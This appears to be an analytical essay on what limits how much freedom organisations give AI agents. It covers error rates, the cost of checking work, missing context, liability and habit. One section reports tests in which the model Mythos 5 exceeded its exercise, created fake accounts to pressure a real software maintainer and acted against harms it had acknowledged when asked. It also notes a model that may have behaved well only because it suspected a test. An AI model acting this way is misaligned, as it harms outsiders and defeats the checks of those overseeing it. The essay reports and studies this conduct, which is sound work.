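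A fair comparison must also include the error rate of whoever does the work now. A clerk who takes a hundred steps to process an insurance claim makes mistakes too, but the insurer has usually designed its procedures to catch them. An AI agent that makes the same number of mistakes may still be worse for the insurer if they are unfamiliar ones that those procedures miss.

### The price of checking

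Even an accurate agent saves little time if a person has to redo its work to find out whether it is right. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this. A worker who does a task by hand bears a cost *C*. If the worker delegates it, the expected cost is

*A* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*qC*,

where *A* is the cost of delegating, *V* the cost of checking, *p* the chance that the AI's work is right, and *q* the chance that the check reveals an error if there is one. The last term appears because a worker who finds an error does the task again by hand.

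Suppose two tasks each take an hour by hand. Delegating either one to an AI takes 2 minutes, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and checks catch 90 percent of its errors. The first task is to write a piece of code, which takes 3 minutes to check by running the tests and reading the result. The second is to write a report on a foreign market, which takes 50 minutes to check by tracing its claims to their sources.

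| | Code | Market report |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating | 2 min | 2 min |
| Checking | 3 min | 50 min |
| Redoing failures, on average | 5.4 min | 5.4 min |
| Total | 10.4 min | 57.4 min |

The same AI saves almost 50 minutes on the code and less than 3 on the report. Even with a perfect AI, the report would take 52 minutes if the worker kept checking it. A better model therefore helps only if people check less. If the worker checked one report in ten, the average time per report would fall to about 7.5 minutes, but at the original error rate about 9 reports in 100 would go out with an undetected error, up from 1 in 100.

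*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses this difference to explain why the first popular AI products were for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, all of which a person can judge in seconds. Checking is harder where feedback is slow. An employer may need a year to find out whether a new employee was a good choice, and will never learn how the rejected applicants would have done. Where people disagree about what a good result is, more time may not settle the matter.

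In science, many people have to repeat the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader, reviewer or AI system that wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If AI lets a laboratory write a paper in a day, and 20 readers each need three hours to check it, the laboratory saves time but the readers spend 60 hours in total. Computer-checked proofs are the exception because a program does the checking, and AI has worked alone for days in mathematics.

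Software's lead in using AI fits the idea that AI spreads where its work is easy to check. Other explanations also fit, since the people who build AI are programmers, code is text, and a programmer can usually reverse a bad change. Marketing fits the idea less well. The Census Bureau found it among the most common uses of AI in American firms, although no test can establish that a slogan is the right one. But a dull slogan does little harm, so few firms give it more than a quick look. The difficulty of checking seems to keep AI out of work only where a mistake would also do serious harm.

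Catalini and colleagues themselves doubt that checking costs will hold AI back for long. They expect competition to push firms into using agents whose work is too expensive to check, since the firm keeps the savings and others bear much of the risk. They call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". Their argument is a theoretical model without measurements, but some behaviour already fits it, such as Claude Code users setting rules that let almost any command run without approval. If they are right, AI will come into wide use despite the cost of checking, and that use will be more dangerous because work goes unchecked.

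They also warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. Claude Code's classifier gives some reason for optimism because it caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But recognising a command that deletes a database is much easier than judging a market report, because no one has a list of mistakes to check the report against.

A person who wants to check less also needs evidence that doing so is safe, which can take months to collect. If someone carefully checks *n* independent cases and finds no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The owner of the furniture shop would need to check 300 replies without finding an error to be this confident that fewer than 1 percent are wrong, and 3,000 for 0.1 percent. At 20 complaints a day, 300 replies take 15 days and 3,000 take five months.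 A new model may arrive before the five months are over, and the old record is then only a rough guide to the new model's errors. Some people who seem timid about relying on AI may still be learning how good the system is.

### What the agent was never told

Ritchie and colleagues found that weaker models failed at basic steps, such as filling in a search form correctly, while stronger models failed mostly at inferring what the instructions didn't state. One task was to find support tickets that belonged under "returns". A customer had written that a child had bought something without permission, the package had just arrived, and they needed a refund. GPT-5 found the message but didn't classify it as a return. The message didn't contain the word "return", so the model had to infer from the package's arrival that the customer had something to send back.

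In the support task, the model had all the information it needed, and a better model would probably have made the inference. The agent in the outage failed for a different reason. The new release had changed the customer database, but the change wasn't recorded anywhere the agent could look, so better reasoning wouldn't have revealed it.

New employees lack local knowledge too, but they pick it up as they work. Margondai and colleagues note that AI models in use have no comparable way to learn continually, because training them on new material tends to erase some of what they learned before. Agents compensate with notes and stored records, but these help only if somebody keeps them up to date, as the Microsoft researchers found with their team's goals.

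An agent would do less harm if it recognised when it was missing something. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which language models usually reported confidence levels of 80 to 100 percent, whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better at judging their own confidence, but an owner who expects an agent to ask when it is unsure depends on an ability that the 2024 research found lacking.

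Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, in which knowing the subject helped users more than being a programmer did. Users who knew the subject could presumably tell the agent what mattered and notice when it went wrong. If so, an organisation may keep a person working with the agent because of what that person knows, even when it trusts the agent to do the work.

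A company could supply missing knowledge by writing down the facts its staff know they have, as the shop owner did on a smaller scale when a page of stock notes fixed the problem of the discontinued table. This works less well for knowledge that staff notice only when someone gets it wrong, such as which supplier never answers on Fridays or which customer needs a phone call instead of an email.

Agents also have more context in software, where much of what they need to know is in the code and its history, whereas much of what they need to know about a sales team is in people's heads. It is therefore hard to tell whether programmers use agents so much because the work is quick to check or because the files contain most of the context. Law could help separate the two explanations, since law firms keep excellent records but often wait years for a judgment. If agents gain a lot of freedom in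 law, missing context was the more important barrier.

### When an agent does what nobody authorised

Even a competent, well-informed agent may do something its user would never have allowed. This happened in July 2026 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines how AI models could be misused. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm. It was the worst of several cases. Liu and Gold (2026) report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 runs.

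The test conditions were unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. The model's task was also to break into a simulated network, which most companies don't ask an agent to do.

In a follow-up with more troubling results, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the researchers replayed the situation in a simulation, where nothing the model did could reach the outside world. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. As the evidence grew, the model more often answered, when asked directly, that going ahead would harm a real person, but it still went ahead in every run they observed when allowed to continue the task, even with 16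 such additions. An explicit note not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions with poor reasoning. For example, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Six of the seven models in this part of their study often took actions that they had said, when asked, would do harm.

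In this situation, these models' answers about whether a plan could hurt anyone were a poor guide to what they would do. Asking an agent that question is therefore a weaker safeguard than an engineer might reasonably expect. Limits such as a network the agent can't leave work whatever it thinks or says.

Conduct also doesn't improve steadily with ability. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not go ahead in the replays, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected a test. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra took similar unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In its September analysis of four other incidents, Anthropic reported that two newer models took severely harmful action in about 30 percent of replays of one scenario, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic considered such conduct unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody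 has told the model to attack anything. But its checks before release had not revealed a problem this serious, so that judgment deserves some caution.

These incidents had a clearer effect on what people demanded than on what they did. Liu and Gold describe growing calls for governments to regulate AI and even slow its development, and Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports calls for independent testing and stronger safeguards. Yet OpenAI launched its personal agents two months after the test and opened them to many more customers in December. If fear of misconduct were the main reason for narrow use, companies would probably have pulled back after July, but at least the sellers of agents did not.

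Perhaps buyers should be more worried than they are. The maintainer of the software project had no part in the test and no say in how much freedom the model got. An organisation that weighs only its own losses will give an agent too much freedom whenever the agent's mistakes would harm outsiders, so someone other than the user has to set some of the limits.

### Law, liability and habit

Legal and organisational barriers are the hardest to measure, because a manager who cites legal obstacles may also distrust the software. The clearest comparisons keep the model the same and change another factor.

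One such change came in June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, Fable 5, over national security concerns. Kumari reports that Anthropic had to suspend access to both. By the end of the month the government had lifted the controls, and a limited group of approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 again. Legal decisions had changed who could use the models within weeks, while the models' capabilities stayed the same. The government acted because it thought the models too capable, whereas the limits listed in 2022 concerned too little capability. But this case is about who may use a model at all, so it provides no evidence on how much freedom an ordinary firm gives one.

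For ordinary firms, liability probably matters more. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that an organisation can't specify in advance how much checking is enough, and knows only that too little will expose it to claims. It also can't easily pay an outside firm to take over the problem, because AI fails in ways that are hard to write into a contract. Hospitals have therefore created oversight roles for doctors, and software teams have added reviews. The paper argues from economic theory and examples, and doesn't measure how much AI use liability prevents.

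If liability is a large part of the problem, insurance could solve some of it without any improvement in the technology. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guaranteed results and absorb the risk themselves. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one claim out of a thousand, at an average loss of $2,000. The expected loss is $2 per claim, and an insurer could charge $3 to cover it. A firm that saves $10 of staff time per claim would pay that. But thousands of firms may run the same model. One faulty update could produce the same mistake in all of them at once, and an insurer that priced the mistakes as independent accidents could go bankrupt.

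The role of habit in keeping AI use narrow is easier to see. The Census Bureau's figures on informal use suggest that some staff use AI before their employers formally adopt it. At OpenAI, agent use among lawyers and recruiters rose most sharply during a month of training and encouragement. A model update could have contributed, but it is unlikely to have made agents so much more useful to lawyers in one month. OpenAI's staff also know the product better than most employers' staff do, so other employers may not see the same rise.

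The European Union has postponed its oversight duties for hiring software, which allows a better test of whether those duties are a serious barrier. If they are, European employers should give such software more freedom now and less as the new deadline approaches, while employers elsewhere using the same models should show no such pattern.

### Which limits would fade

The explanations make different predictions about what will widen the use of AI, and about how much better models will help.

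| Main barrier | Use should widen when | Effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Error rates fall, in all kinds of organisation at about the same time | Large |
| Checking | Someone invents a cheaper check, even for an old model | Small, unless people then check less |
| Missing knowledge | Organisations record what their staff know and let agents read it | Helps agents infer what is unsaid, but can't supply unrecorded facts |
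| Misconduct | Agents work where they can't reach outsiders | Uncertain, and possibly harmful |
| Liability and law | Courts, insurers or lawmakers settle who pays | Small |
| Habit | Employers train staff and redesign jobs | Small |

Developments in 2026 support more than one row of the table. Long requests to OpenAI's Codex grew rapidly, as one would expect if models had been making too many errors and now make fewer. But the companies that use AI most also pulled much further ahead of typical ones. They could all buy the same models, so most of that gap must come from differences in their work, records, rules or habits. Most plausibly, errors limit how much freedom an agent can sensibly have, and most organisations are some way below that limit for other reasons.

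Some of the limits would make sense even if the agent never made a mistake, such as those that protect a language learner's practice or residents' say in city planning. Someone who loses a job or a benefit may also reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, so keeping people in charge of such decisions isn't a sign that a company is behind on the technology.

Most limits exist because the agent might be wrong, and these should change with the evidence. The shop owner who approves every refund could record the reason and the result that would justify raising the limit, such as 300 carefully checked refunds without an error. Without that record, the owner may still be approving $20 refunds in three years, or may be approving them without reading them by the second week.

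Limits on what an agent can reach need separate consideration, because a clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Three hundred good refunds are little evidence of what the agent would do if it could not complete a task by permitted means, which was Mythos 5's situation when it turned against the software project. The owner could let the agent decide many more refunds on its own and still keep it from opening accounts in other people's names.
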